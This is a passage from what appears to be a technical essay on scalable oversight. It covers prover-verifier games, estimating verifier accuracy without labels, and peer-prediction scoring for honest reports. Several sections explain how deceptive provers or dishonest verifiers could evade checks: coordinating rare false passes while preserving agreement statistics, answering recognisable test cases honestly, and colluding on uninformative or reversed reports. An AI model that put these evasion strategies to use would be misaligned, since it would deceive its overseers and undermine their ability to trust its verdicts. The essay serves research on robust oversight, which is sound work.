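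In two further tests, Sonnet was given the correct answer and told to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 defences in one test. In the other, Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model and was told to keep its defence convincing, and Haiku accepted 18. The difference could easily be chance. Haiku had accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes, perhaps because those were concentrated on questions hard for both models.

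These results don't provide values for $q$ or $c$. No people took part, so the results contain no information about human attention or fatigue. The verifier model did not carry out prescribed checks or use an evidence threshold. The results also cover only two prompted styles of deception, a very small sample of what an adversarial prover could try.

### Where a false-pass bound can come from

The theorem takes $q$ as given, so someone has to justify it for each task. Random sampling justifies $q$ for the schedule, provided the list of requirements is complete and the prover cannot change it during the review.

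But sampling takes many checks when a false claim may violate only one requirement. For a list of $J$ requirements, 5% soundness takes about $3J/c$ random checks, roughly three times as many as checking everything once. For a ten-session schedule with 100 requirements and $c=0.9$, the organiser needs 332 checks. If only one check in five is random and the others follow up suspicious answers, the number rises to 1,663, because the follow-up questions have no proven chance of finding a conflict.

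Freivalds's test takes much less computation because a single wrong entry shows up for at least half of the possible vectors. Many interactive proofs similarly re-encode a claim so that one error affects a large share of the possible checks. Nobody knows how to do this for an informal argument, such as a case for an economic policy.

Exact checkers are another source. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, gives $q=0$ for the formal statement if the program is correct. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the claim people care about. Similarly, comparing the schedule with the organiser's records would not reveal any errors in the records.

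### Training a verifier against deceptive provers

When a task offers neither of these, a developer can try to train a verifier that no prover can fool. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the basic method. The verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, so it helps the verifier when the correct answer is yes and deceives it when the correct answer is no.

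"Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games" shows that the order of moves matters when the prover always argues for yes. If the prover has to commit to a strategy first, its best choice is to send uninformative messages, since informative ones would also help the verifier recognise the cases where the answer is no. If both choose at once, a sound and complete proof system is an equilibrium (neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone), but so is a situation in which the verifier ignores every message. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, it has to prepare for the prover's best reply. Every equilibrium is then sound and complete, provided the verifier has a sound and complete rule available.

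To test what training finds in practice, Anil and colleagues used small images containing one plus sign, either red or blue. The verifier could examine only part of each image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages directly to fool it. About 99% of the verifier's yes answers were still correct, compared with 0% for a verifier trained with a cooperative prover. They acknowledge that their search may have missed some false proofs.

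Hammond and Adam-Day later showed that the link between equilibria and valid proofs depends on restrictions in this game, such as limiting the prover to a single deterministic message. Their own version allows several rounds and has both players optimise worst-case losses. When the verifier commits to its strategy first, the approximate equilibria of this version are exactly the valid proof systems. But a developer would have to find such an equilibrium and, with only a limited set of examples, minimise the worst-case loss over all inputs. Their experiments did not use the more advanced methods they propose for this, and they warn that the approach does not yet guarantee safety.

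Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. They prompted one model to act either as a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct and convincing solutions, or as a "sneaky" one, rewarded for wrong and convincing solutions. In each round they used known answers to train a smaller verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, then trained the provers against it.

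The verifiers became harder to fool. Those with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted every attack after the initial round, within a limit of 8,000 training steps, while those with a thousandth remained exploitable until the fourth round. People with 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful prover's work but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, although the latter result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

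The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) avoid it in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their experiments with small models, this method reached 56.9% accuracy, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the older method. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, and their training still required known answers.

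None of this training guarantees a value of $q$ below 1. Kirchner and colleagues say they have no simple way to test a verifier against all sneaky provers. A failed attack shows only that one search, within its limits, didn't find a wrong proof that the verifier accepts. Suppose a verifier accepts one in a million wrong proofs of some claim. Ten thousand random attempts would have only about a 1% chance of finding one, but a stronger prover might learn to construct one directly. If the verifier accepts that proof every time, $q=1$ for this claim, and repeating the check adds no evidence.

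Developers can also train only the prover. Zhang and colleagues describe work on "self-proving" models, which learn to convince a fixed, hand-written verifier that is already sound against every prover. Training then affects only how often the model can prove its true claims. However, someone first has to write a sound verifier for the task.

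## Can error rates be learned without known answers?

The calculations so far have used error rates measured against correct answers. Iyengar's method needs a labeled pilot sample, and the appeals of Cai and colleagues need a second verifier that the overseer can trust. An overseer with neither can still count how often the verifiers agree with one another and, under certain assumptions, use those counts to work out how accurate each verifier is.

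### The Dawid–Skene model

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard model for this problem in 1979. Their example came from medicine, where several clinicians may question the same patient and record different answers, and nobody knows the true one. The model assumes that every item has a true label, that every observer has fixed error rates, and that the observers' errors are independent given the true label. The unknowns are the error rates and the share of items with each label.

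Dawid and Skene estimated these unknowns with the expectation-maximization algorithm. Applied to proofs, the algorithm starts from a guess about which ones are correct, such as the majority verdict on each. It computes every verifier's error rates as if this guess were true, then uses those rates and Bayes' rule to update the probability that each proof is correct. It repeats these two steps until the estimates converge. A verifier that often disagrees with the others gets higher estimated error rates, so its verdicts count for less in the next round. The starting guess matters because the algorithm can converge to a solution that is only locally the best.

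Knowing the verifiers' error rates can change the verdict on a proof. Suppose half of the proofs are correct, and verifiers A, B and C have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on both correct and wrong proofs. If A passes a proof that B and C both fail, the odds that it is correct are $9\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac37\approx0.96$, so it is about as likely to be correct as not. If A's accuracy were 0.95, the odds would be about 2, and the proof would probably be correct even though the majority rejected it.

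### From agreement to accuracy

For three verifiers with symmetric errors, we can find the accuracies with a short formula instead of an algorithm. Two verifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are conditionally independent and their accuracies are $a_i$ and $a_j$, then

$$P(i\text{ and }j\text{ agree})=a_ia_j+(1-a_i)(1-a_j).$$

If A, B and C have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, then A and B agree on $0.72+0.02=0.74$ of the proofs, A and C on 0.66, and B and C on 0.62. The overseer can observe these three agreement rates without knowing which proofs are correct.

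To go backwards, double each agreement rate and subtract 1. Call the result $c_{ij}$. A little algebra shows that it factors:

$$c_{ij}=2P(i\text{ and }j\text{ agree})-1=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1).$$

The factor $2a_i-1$ measures how far a verifier is above chance. It is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect verifier. Multiplying the two equations that involve A and dividing by the third cancels B and C:

$$(2a_A-1)^2=\frac{c_{AB}\,c_{AC}}{c_{BC}}=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64.$$

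So $2a_A-1=0.8$ and $a_A=0.9$. The same step gives $\sqrt{0.36}=0.6$ for B and $\sqrt{0.16}=0.4$ for C, which are accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7.

Taking the positive square root assumes that the verifiers are better than chance on the whole. The overseer has to assume this because agreement rates can't confirm it. Verifiers with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree at the same rates as verifiers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, because reversing every verdict leaves all the agreements unchanged.

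The formula also needs enough data. In a sample of 100 proofs, B and C could easily agree on 57 instead of the expected 62. Then $c_{BC}=0.14$, and the formula gives $(2a_A-1)^2\approx1.10$, which is above its maximum possible value of 1. This happens because the formula divides by a number close to zero, so a verifier that is barely better than a coin toss makes the estimates for the others unstable.

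### Unequal errors and rare correct proofs

Real verifiers usually have different false-pass and false-fail rates, and correct proofs may be rare. Ariel Jaffe, Boaz Nadler and Yuval Kluger solved this more general problem in 2015, and Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, build on their solution. Let $p$ be the share of correct proofs, and let $t_i$ and $f_i$ be verifier $i$'s true-pass and false-pass rates. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The covariance between two verifiers' verdicts is then

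$$C_{ij}=p(1-p)(t_i-f_i)(t_j-f_j).$$

The same multiplication and division as before gives $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(t_i-f_i)$ for each verifier. To separate $p$ from the error rates, we need the verdicts of three verifiers at once. Let $T_{ijk}$ be the average product of their three deviations from their own pass rates. Then

$$\frac{T_{ijk}}{C_{ij}}=(1-2p)(t_k-f_k).$$

Dividing this by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(t_k-f_k)$ leaves a quantity that depends only on $p$. Once $p$ is known, we can use verifier $i$'s overall pass rate $s_i$ to compute $t_i=s_i+(1-p)(t_i-f_i)$ and $f_i=s_i-p(t_i-f_i)$.

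Three verifiers are just enough to learn the error rates. Each verifier has two, so with $p$ there are seven unknowns. Their verdicts can form eight patterns of pass and fail, whose frequencies add up to 1, so there are seven independent equations. Since no equation is left over, the data can't test the assumption of conditional independence. Four verifiers give 15 equations for nine unknowns, which makes some tests possible.

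The covariances shrink when correct proofs are rare. If 1% of proofs are correct, the covariances are about 25 times smaller than if half are, and sampling noise can easily hide them. The method therefore needs the most data on hard tasks, where an overseer most needs help.

### When two verifiers are copies

If B and C are instead two identical verifiers of accuracy 0.8, and A stays at 0.9, the copies agree with each other on every proof and each agrees with A on 74% of them. For a copy, the formula gives $(1\times0.48)/0.48=1$, which implies perfect accuracy. For A it gives $0.48^2/1\approx0.23$, whose square root is 0.48, which implies an accuracy of 0.74. An overseer who trusts these estimates will always follow the copies and be right 80% of the time, though following A would make them right 90% of the time.

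Two perfect verifiers and an independent one with accuracy 0.74 would produce the same verdicts with exactly the same frequencies, so no algorithm could distinguish the two cases from the data.

Even if the copies aren't identical, the formula ranks both weaker verifiers above A when their errors have a correlation of more than about 0.19. At 0.56, the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured among three frontier models, it gives the weaker pair 0.92 and A 0.78.

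Verifiers can also agree because they all track something other than correctness. Suppose that A, B and C judge whether a proof is well written, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Half of the proofs are well written, and 60% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the others. The agreement rates are again 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62, so the formula again gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. But as judgments of correctness, the verifiers' verdicts have accuracies of only 0.58, 0.56 and 0.54. The formula measures how well each verifier tracks the property they all respond to, so the overseer needs other evidence that this property is correctness.

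### How closely language models' errors coincide

Studies by Hossain and colleagues and by Kohli showed that language models often violate the independence assumption by a wide margin. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves. If this trend continues, stronger verifiers will each be more accurate, but their agreement will be less informative.

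Lee and colleagues measured correlations between seven verifiers on Humanity's Last Exam, holding fixed whether the answer was correct. The verifiers formed two main groups. One contained two older open models, and the other contained GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the only one of these four not from OpenAI, so choosing verifiers from different developers doesn't guarantee independence. Correlations were much weaker among nine smaller open models on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. Dependence therefore has to be measured separately for each task and set of verifiers.

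Lee and colleagues applied the 2015 method directly to verdicts from up to 33 verifiers. In 7 of 10 settings, it chose worse answers than a plain average of the verifiers' scores. Learning the verifiers' accuracies from their agreement was therefore often worse than not learning them at all, at least without some protection against correlated errors.

### Weaver

Weaver, first released in 2025, combines many weak verifiers to choose the best answer from a large set of candidates. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, used 33 open models as verifiers, some of them reward models and others language models prompted to act as judges. The success rates of individual verifiers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so weighting them could help. Weighted combinations beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points when all the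 correct answers were available, but their accuracy fell by about 20% on average when only 1% of the questions had labels.

Weaver uses that 1% only to estimate $p$, the share of correct candidates. It turns each verifier's scores into pass or fail and discards verifiers that look uninformative. Then it searches for the true-pass and false-pass rates that best reproduce how often each verifier passes an answer and how often each pair of verifiers gives each combination of verdicts. With $p$ known, these frequencies are enough without the three-way term. Finally, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate each candidate's probability of being correct and chooses the candidate with the highest. Both the search and the Bayes' rule calculation assume conditional independence.

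Llama 3.3 70B produced 100 candidate answers per question on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. A single candidate was right 68.4% of the time on average, and the most common answer was right 72.2% of the time. Selecting an answer with Weaver raised accuracy to 87.7%, close to the 91.9% that a perfect verifier would have achieved. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compare this with 86.7% for o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025.

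That comparison may not hold. When Lee and colleagues reran Weaver's published code, they got 64.1% on GPQA Diamond instead of the reported 72.1%, a difference they attribute to typos in the original tables. The other three results matched. With the lower figure, Weaver's average is 85.7%, which is below o3-mini's but still far above the average from choosing the most common answer.

These results show that the method can work well even though its main assumption is false. Choosing the best candidate requires only a roughly correct ranking, which the method may produce even if its estimated accuracies are wrong. Using the estimated probabilities to certify an answer would be much riskier, because correlated verifiers make those probabilities too extreme.

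Weaver also depends on its verifiers being better than chance. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026) used Weaver to combine verdicts from small programs, written by GPT-5.4, that checked whether a room plan or poster matched its description. Weaver failed when it used only its own filter, which removes verifiers that pass or fail almost everything. It worked after the researchers also screened the programs against about ten labeled layouts, and it then generally beat the other ways of combining the programs' verdicts. Ten labels are easy to get for room plans, which a person can judge at a glance, but not for research-level proofs.

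### FUSE

FUSE (Fully Unsupervised Score Ensembling) uses no labels, but it assumes that more than half of the verifiers are better than chance and that any three of them have conditionally independent errors. Lee and colleagues don't expect the raw scores to meet the second condition, so FUSE looks for a way of turning scores into verdicts that comes closer to meeting it.

To do that, FUSE needs to detect dependence without labels, and it uses the ratio $T_{ijk}/C_{ij}$. If the errors are conditionally independent, this ratio equals $(1-2p)(t_k-f_k)$, which doesn't depend on verifiers $i$ and $j$, so it should be the same for every pair $i,j$. FUSE measures how much the ratio varies between pairs and adjusts each verifier's passing threshold to minimize that variation.

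It then estimates the error rates with the 2015 method. For each group of three verifiers, it computes the probability that a candidate is correct, then averages these probabilities over all groups. It uses the averages as provisional labels to train a simple statistical model on the original scores, and this model picks the final answer. This last stage avoids assuming that the errors of all the verifiers are jointly independent, which is a stronger condition than independence within every group of three.

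The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct answer. Each method chose from 100 candidates per question in the Llama rows and 50 in the others. All figures come from Lee and colleagues, who provided Weaver with labels for 5% of the questions.

| Generator and questions | Random candidate | Average of verifier scores | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA Diamond | 42.3 | 57.6 | 64.1 | 64.4 |
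| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 69.9 | 87.0 | 90.2 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA Diamond | 28.3 | 38.4 | 46.5 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 49.9 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1 | 51.4 | 51.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, Olympiad shortlist | 53.3 | 63.8 | 62.1 | 63.8 |

FUSE roughly matched Weaver without using labels, and it did better than the Dawid–Skene algorithm in every Llama setting. Labels can be a disadvantage if they come from the wrong task. On a mixture of five benchmarks with the 8B model, FUSE's lead over Weaver grew from 4.3 points to 6.8 when all of Weaver's labels came from a single benchmark.

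The results on Humanity's Last Exam are much less encouraging. Lee and colleagues kept only the 649 questions for which at least one candidate answer was correct, so a perfect verifier would have scored 100%. FUSE improved on a random choice by 2.2 points, about the size of the sampling error. The strong verifiers' errors also formed a group on these questions, and a method that learns from agreement can't extract information that the verifiers lack.

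FUSE's measure of dependence can also miss dependent errors. Large variation in the ratios proves dependence, but small variation does not rule it out. When half of the candidates are correct and errors are symmetric, all the three-way terms $T_{ijk}$ are zero, so the measure is zero even if some of the verifiers are exact copies of each other.

Both papers suggest training a model against the combined verdict, but neither method has a published test of this. The experiments use the verdict to choose among answers that the generator had already written, so they don't test whether a model would learn to exploit errors that most of the verifiers share.

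### Deciding whether another verdict is worth having

VStress approaches the problem from the other side. It accepts that labels are necessary and uses them to decide which verifier to consult next. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VStress*, start with a labeled calibration set on which every verifier has reported. From it they estimate how much verifier $j$'s verdict $V_j$ would reveal about the correct answer $Y$, given the verdicts $V_S$ already collected. The measure is the conditional mutual information

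$$D(j\mid S)=I(Y;V_j\mid V_S).$$

VStress gives a score of zero to an exact copy of a verifier it has already consulted, however accurate the copy is, so a weaker verifier that makes different mistakes can score higher. It lowers each estimated score to allow for statistical uncertainty, divides it by the cost of the call, and consults the verifier with the highest result. It stops when the answer is clear enough, and abstains if it runs out of budget or no remaining verifier is worth its cost.

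The clearest evidence comes from a simulation in which Hu and colleagues produced five verdicts by flipping known labels 35% of the time. When the verdicts had independent errors, a majority vote raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) by 0.11 compared with a single verdict. They then made the other four verdicts copy the first more and more often. The gain was zero when the four always copied it.

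As copying increased, the verdicts agreed more often, but their agreement was weaker evidence that they were right. With independent errors, at least four of the five verdicts agreed on 49% of the items, and the majority was right on 89% of those. With full copying, all five agreed on every item but were right on only 66%. An overseer who treats agreement as evidence of accuracy would be most confident under full copying.

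The gains from choosing verifiers adaptively were smaller. With the same total number of calls, balanced accuracy was 0.605 with one verdict per item, 0.638 with five, and 0.654 with VStress, which averaged 3.4. In a separate test, five verifiers with weakly related errors reached 0.802, while five calls to one verifier reached 0.722, almost the same as the 0.719 from a single call.

Hu and colleagues also report that errors overlapped by 78% between repeated calls to one model, 54% between models of the same family, and 32% between families. The order is plausible, but the same table lists both a disagreement rate of 43% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 for models from different families. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, so it can't exceed the agreement rate, which would be 57%. Unless the two numbers describe different comparisons, at least one of them is wrong, and the exact overlaps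 need confirmation from another study.

### Errors alike by accident or on purpose

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make correlated errors even without intending to deceive, because the systems share weights, data and training methods. They warn that an overseer who misjudges this correlation could be far too confident about a system's safety, even if each piece of evidence is sound.

A few labels can often expose accidental correlation, because the verifiers do not react to being checked. In the example of the two copies, A and the copies disagree on 26% of proofs, and A is right in 69% of these. If the overseer has an expert who can settle five randomly chosen disagreements, there is a more than 99% chance that the expert will find the copies wrong at least once, which contradicts their supposedly perfect accuracy.

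Dishonest verifiers that imitate reliable ones can choose where to err. Suppose two of them report honestly on 99% of proofs and coordinate false passes on the rest. Their agreement rates with other verifiers change by at most one percentage point, so they keep their high estimated accuracies and the extra weight these earn. If they can recognise the expert's test cases, they can also answer all of those honestly. VStress has an alarm that compares verdict frequencies, disagreements and failed calls with the calibration data, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a change that preserves these statistics. Accidental changes will often disturb at least one of the statistics, but dishonest verifiers can try to preserve them all.

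## Can scoring make honest reports the best strategy when nobody has the answers?

A dishonest verifier chooses its report, so an overseer who controls the verifier's reward may be able to make honesty the best choice. The reward could be money for a person or training reward for a model. If the overseer knew the correct answers, rewarding correct reports would be enough. Peer prediction uses other verifiers' reports in place of the answers.

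Suppose verifiers A and B read the same proofs, half of which are correct. Each forms the right opinion of a proof 80% of the time, and their errors are independent given whether the proof is correct. Economists call this private opinion a signal. A verifier is honest if it reports its signal, even when the signal is wrong.

### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule pays each verifier 1 when their reports on a proof match and 0 otherwise. Honest verifiers earn $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$ on average. If both always say "pass", they each earn 1 without reading the proofs.

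Honesty is still an equilibrium here. If B is honest and A thinks a proof is correct, B will pass it with probability 0.68, so A should pass it too. But always passing is also an equilibrium, because if B passes every proof, A can only lose by failing one. Economists call this equilibrium uninformative because the reports don't depend on the signals.

When wrong proofs are rare, honesty is not even an equilibrium. Suppose 90% of the proofs are correct and A sees what looks like a gap in one. Most such gaps are A's own mistakes, so the proof is wrong with probability only 31%, and an honest B will pass it with probability 62%. A therefore expects a higher score for passing the proof than for reporting the gap, and the overseer doesn't hear about the gap even when it is real.

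### Scoring a forecast of the other report

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser, who introduced peer prediction in 2005, solved the problem of the verifier who expects to be in the minority by using a proper scoring rule. Such a rule pays for a probability forecast so that forecasters expect to earn most by giving their true beliefs. One example is the quadratic rule, which gives a forecast the score $1-(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what happened.

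The overseer knows how the two signals are related, so it can turn A's report into a forecast of B's report and score A on the accuracy of that forecast. In the pool with 90% correct proofs, "fail" becomes a forecast that B will pass the proof with probability 62%, and "pass" becomes a forecast of 78%. If A has found a gap, it should believe the probability is 62%, so it scores higher on average by reporting the gap (0.763) than by hiding it (0.735).

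*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) restates the theorem that honest reporting is a strict equilibrium, meaning that a verifier who departs from it alone earns strictly less. The theorem requires that the verifiers have a common prior (the same beliefs, before reading, about which signals they will all receive), that different signals lead to different forecasts, and that the overseer know the prior. It needs only two verifiers and one task.

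However, the theorem doesn't rule out equilibria that pay more than honesty. In the balanced example, honest verifiers earn 0.78 each, and verifiers who always pass earn 0.90. A different scoring rule would not fix this, because with two verifiers, one task and only pass or fail to report, any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites this 2005 result by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings.

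Rewarding A only for the improvement over a forecast made without its report doesn't solve the problem either. That baseline forecast gives B a 50% chance of passing the proof, and it always scores 0.75. A then earns about 0.03 by being honest and about 0.15 by always passing. The baseline is wrong because the overseer computed it for an honest B and doesn't know B's actual strategy.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

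Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) gets the baseline from the verifiers. Many of them judge the same proof, and each also forecasts what share of the others will pass it. A report earns an information score, which compares how common the report is with how common another verifier, chosen at random, expected it to be:

$$\text{information score}=\log\frac{\text{share of verifiers who gave this report}}{\text{share that the other verifier forecast}}.$$

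If a proof in the balanced pool is correct, 80% of honest verifiers pass it. Those who think it is correct forecast 68% passes and the rest forecast 32%, so the average forecast is about 61%. Passes are more common than forecast, so a pass earns a positive score. If the proof is wrong, passes are less common than forecast, so a pass earns a negative score. A verifier who thinks the proof is correct therefore expects a score of 0.126 from reporting "pass" and $-0.434$ from "fail", using natural logarithms.

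If everyone always passes, everyone also forecasts 100% passes. The ratio is 1 and the score is 0.

The scoring also rewards honesty from a verifier who expects to be in the minority. In the pool with 90% correct proofs, a verifier who finds a gap expects most others to pass the proof, but it also expects "fail" to be more common than the others forecast. Its expected score is 0.127 if it reports the gap and $-0.313$ if it hides it.

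A separate score, based on a proper scoring rule, rewards accurate forecasts. With equal weights, the two scores cancel on average when everyone is honest, so Prelec gives the information score more weight. Honest reports and forecasts then form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher total score. The overseer doesn't need to know the prior, but the verifiers must share one. Their signals must also be independent given the true state of the world, and there must be infinitely many verifiers. With finitely many, the theorem doesn't guarantee even that honesty is an equilibrium. Later researchers adapted the method to small groups, but Kong and Schoenebeck point out that most of them did not analyse the dishonest equilibria.

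### Subtracting agreement across different tasks

An overseer with several tasks can do without both the forecasts and the crowd. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, pay verifiers for agreeing on the same task and subtract how often they agree on different tasks. Suppose A and B both judge proof 1, A also judges proof 2, and B also judges proof 3. Each verifier's score is

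$$\mathbf{1}[\text{A and B agree on proof 1}]-\mathbf{1}[\text{A's report on proof 2 equals B's report on proof 3}].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Honest verifiers agree on the same proof 68% of the time and on unrelated proofs 50% of the time, so they earn $0.68-0.50=0.18$. If both pass every proof, they always agree and earn $1-1=0$. Tossing coins earns $0.5-0.5=0$.

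The average score is twice the covariance between the two verdicts, so in the notation used earlier for estimating error rates without labels it equals

$$2p(1-p)(t_A-f_A)(t_B-f_B).$$

If one verifier's reports don't depend on the proof, its true-pass and false-pass rates are equal ($t=f$), so both verifiers score 0. Partial dishonesty lowers the score proportionately. If A passes half of the proofs in which it found a gap, $t_A-f_A$ falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the score falls from 0.18 to 0.09.

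If only 1% of proofs are correct ($p=0.01$), an honest verifier scores about 0.007. Reading a proof takes effort, so the overseer has to multiply the scores by enough to make up for it. If that effort is equivalent to losing 1 point per scored proof, the multiplier must exceed about 6 in the balanced pool and about 140 when 1% of proofs are correct.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working carefully and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any verifier a higher reward. The result requires only two verifiers and three tasks. The overseer doesn't need to know the prior, but every verifier must be right at least half the time. The tasks must also look alike in advance and arrive in random order, so that the verifiers can't tell which reports the overseer will compare.

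Honesty is not a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do). If B reverses all its reports, an honest A earns $0.32-0.50=-0.18$, but A can get back to 0.18 by reversing its own reports too.

### More than two possible reports

Suppose the verifiers can also report a minor gap. The table gives the probability of each pair of honest reports on the same proof.

| | B: correct | B: minor gap | B: wrong |
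|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A: minor gap | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| A: wrong | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Honest verifiers give the same report on the same proof 62% of the time and on different proofs 38% of the time, so they earn the difference, 0.24. If both call every minor gap "wrong", the two rates rise to 80% and 50%, and they earn 0.30. Merging the two reports increases what they earn because when A honestly reports "minor gap", B is more likely than usual to report "wrong".

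Simple agreement scoring makes honesty strictly best (except for relabelled reports) only if each signal makes every different signal less likely. This condition often fails when reports have a natural order, as grades do. Shnayder and colleagues looked at 325,523 peer assessments of student work from 17 online courses, covering 104 questions. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

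The Correlated Agreement mechanism counts two reports as matching whenever they occur together more often than they would by chance. In the example, "minor gap" and "wrong" now match, and honest reporting scores 0.30. Merging the two also scores 0.30, so it now ties with honest reporting instead of beating it.

Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness. No combination of strategies scores higher than honesty, and strategies that ignore the signals score strictly lower. The guarantee holds for any number of possible reports, again with only two verifiers and three tasks. The overseer must either know which pairs of signals are positively correlated or estimate this from the reports. If it estimates, the guarantee is only approximate, and the number of tasks required grows with the cube of the number of possible reports.

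### Misreporting can only lose information

Kong and Schoenebeck explain why such different rules work. They propose paying A for the mutual information between its reports and B's, which measures how much one tells about the other. Shannon's version is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)},$$

and it is 0 when the reports are independent.

A can learn about B's report only through A's own signal. If A alters that signal before reporting it, by a fixed rule or at random, the result can't contain more information about B's report than the signal did. This is the data processing inequality. It holds whatever B does with its own signal, so honesty is a dominant strategy for A. A misreport by A can't raise B's score either.

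Other measures of information have the same property. One adds up the absolute differences between how often each pair of reports occurs and how often it would occur if the reports were independent. Half of this sum is 0.18 for honest verifiers in the balanced example, the same as the Dasgupta–Ghosh score. If B reverses its reports, the Dasgupta–Ghosh score for an honest A becomes $-0.18$, but the information measure stays at 0.18 because it doesn't depend on the direction of the relationship.

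To compute this payment exactly, the overseer must know the joint frequencies of the reports, so the theorem assumes infinitely many similar tasks. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) later replaced this with a fixed number. For pass or fail reports, a few tasks can be enough because the overseer can compute the Dasgupta–Ghosh score on two separate batches of proofs and multiply the two scores. If each verifier uses the same strategy on every proof, the average product is the square of the average score. This is $0.18^2\approx0.03$ both when A and B are honest and when A is honest but B reverses every report.

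The table compares the guarantees, with the average pay in the balanced pass-or-fail example.

| Scoring rule | Status of honest reporting | Prior beliefs | Verifiers and tasks | Honest | Always pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, quadratic score | Strict equilibrium | Common, and the overseer knows them | 2 verifiers, 1 task | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum, information score | Equilibrium with the highest total pay | Common, but the overseer need not know them | Infinitely many verifiers, 1 task | 0.13 | 0 |
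| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Equilibrium, and none pays more | The overseer need not know them | 2 verifiers, 3 tasks | 0.18 | 0 |
| Correlated Agreement | Equilibrium, and none pays more | The overseer knows which signals are positively correlated | 2 verifiers, 3 tasks | 0.18 | 0 |
| Mutual information | Dominant strategy | The overseer need not know them | 2 verifiers, infinitely many tasks | 0.18 | 0 |

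A common prior is a strong assumption for people with different experience or models with different training data. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) relax this assumption in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, for a scoring rule they apply to language models. They prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the priors don't differ too much and the pool of participants is large enough.

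### What a verifier does when the others don't try

None of these rules removes the uninformative equilibria. If B passes everything, A's average Dasgupta–Ghosh score is 0 whatever A does. Honesty is then no worse than any other strategy, but if reading takes effort, A does best by not reading. The same is true under the mutual information rule. Kong and Schoenebeck show that a verifier will work and report honestly once it expects enough others to do so, and that it must expect more of them to do so when the work takes more effort.

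Experiments on people have given mixed results. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative equilibria. Shnayder and colleagues add that one of the first three offered many possible reports, which made it harder for participants to coordinate on the same one.

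The theorems also assume that verifiers care only about the score. This excludes, for example, Shnayder and colleagues' reviewer who wants to send customers to a restaurant. Suppose a client pays A an extra 60 for every pass. If B is honest and A finds a gap, reporting it raises the chance of agreement from 0.32 to 0.68, so each point of score must be worth more than $60/0.36\approx167$ to outweigh the bribe. If the client has also bribed B, and B always passes, no value per point is large enough, because A's score averages 0 whatever A reports and passing still earns the bribe.

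### Reversed reports

If A and B both reverse every report, their agreement rates stay the same, so they still earn 0.18, as much as they would for honest reports. The overseer then accepts mostly wrong proofs.

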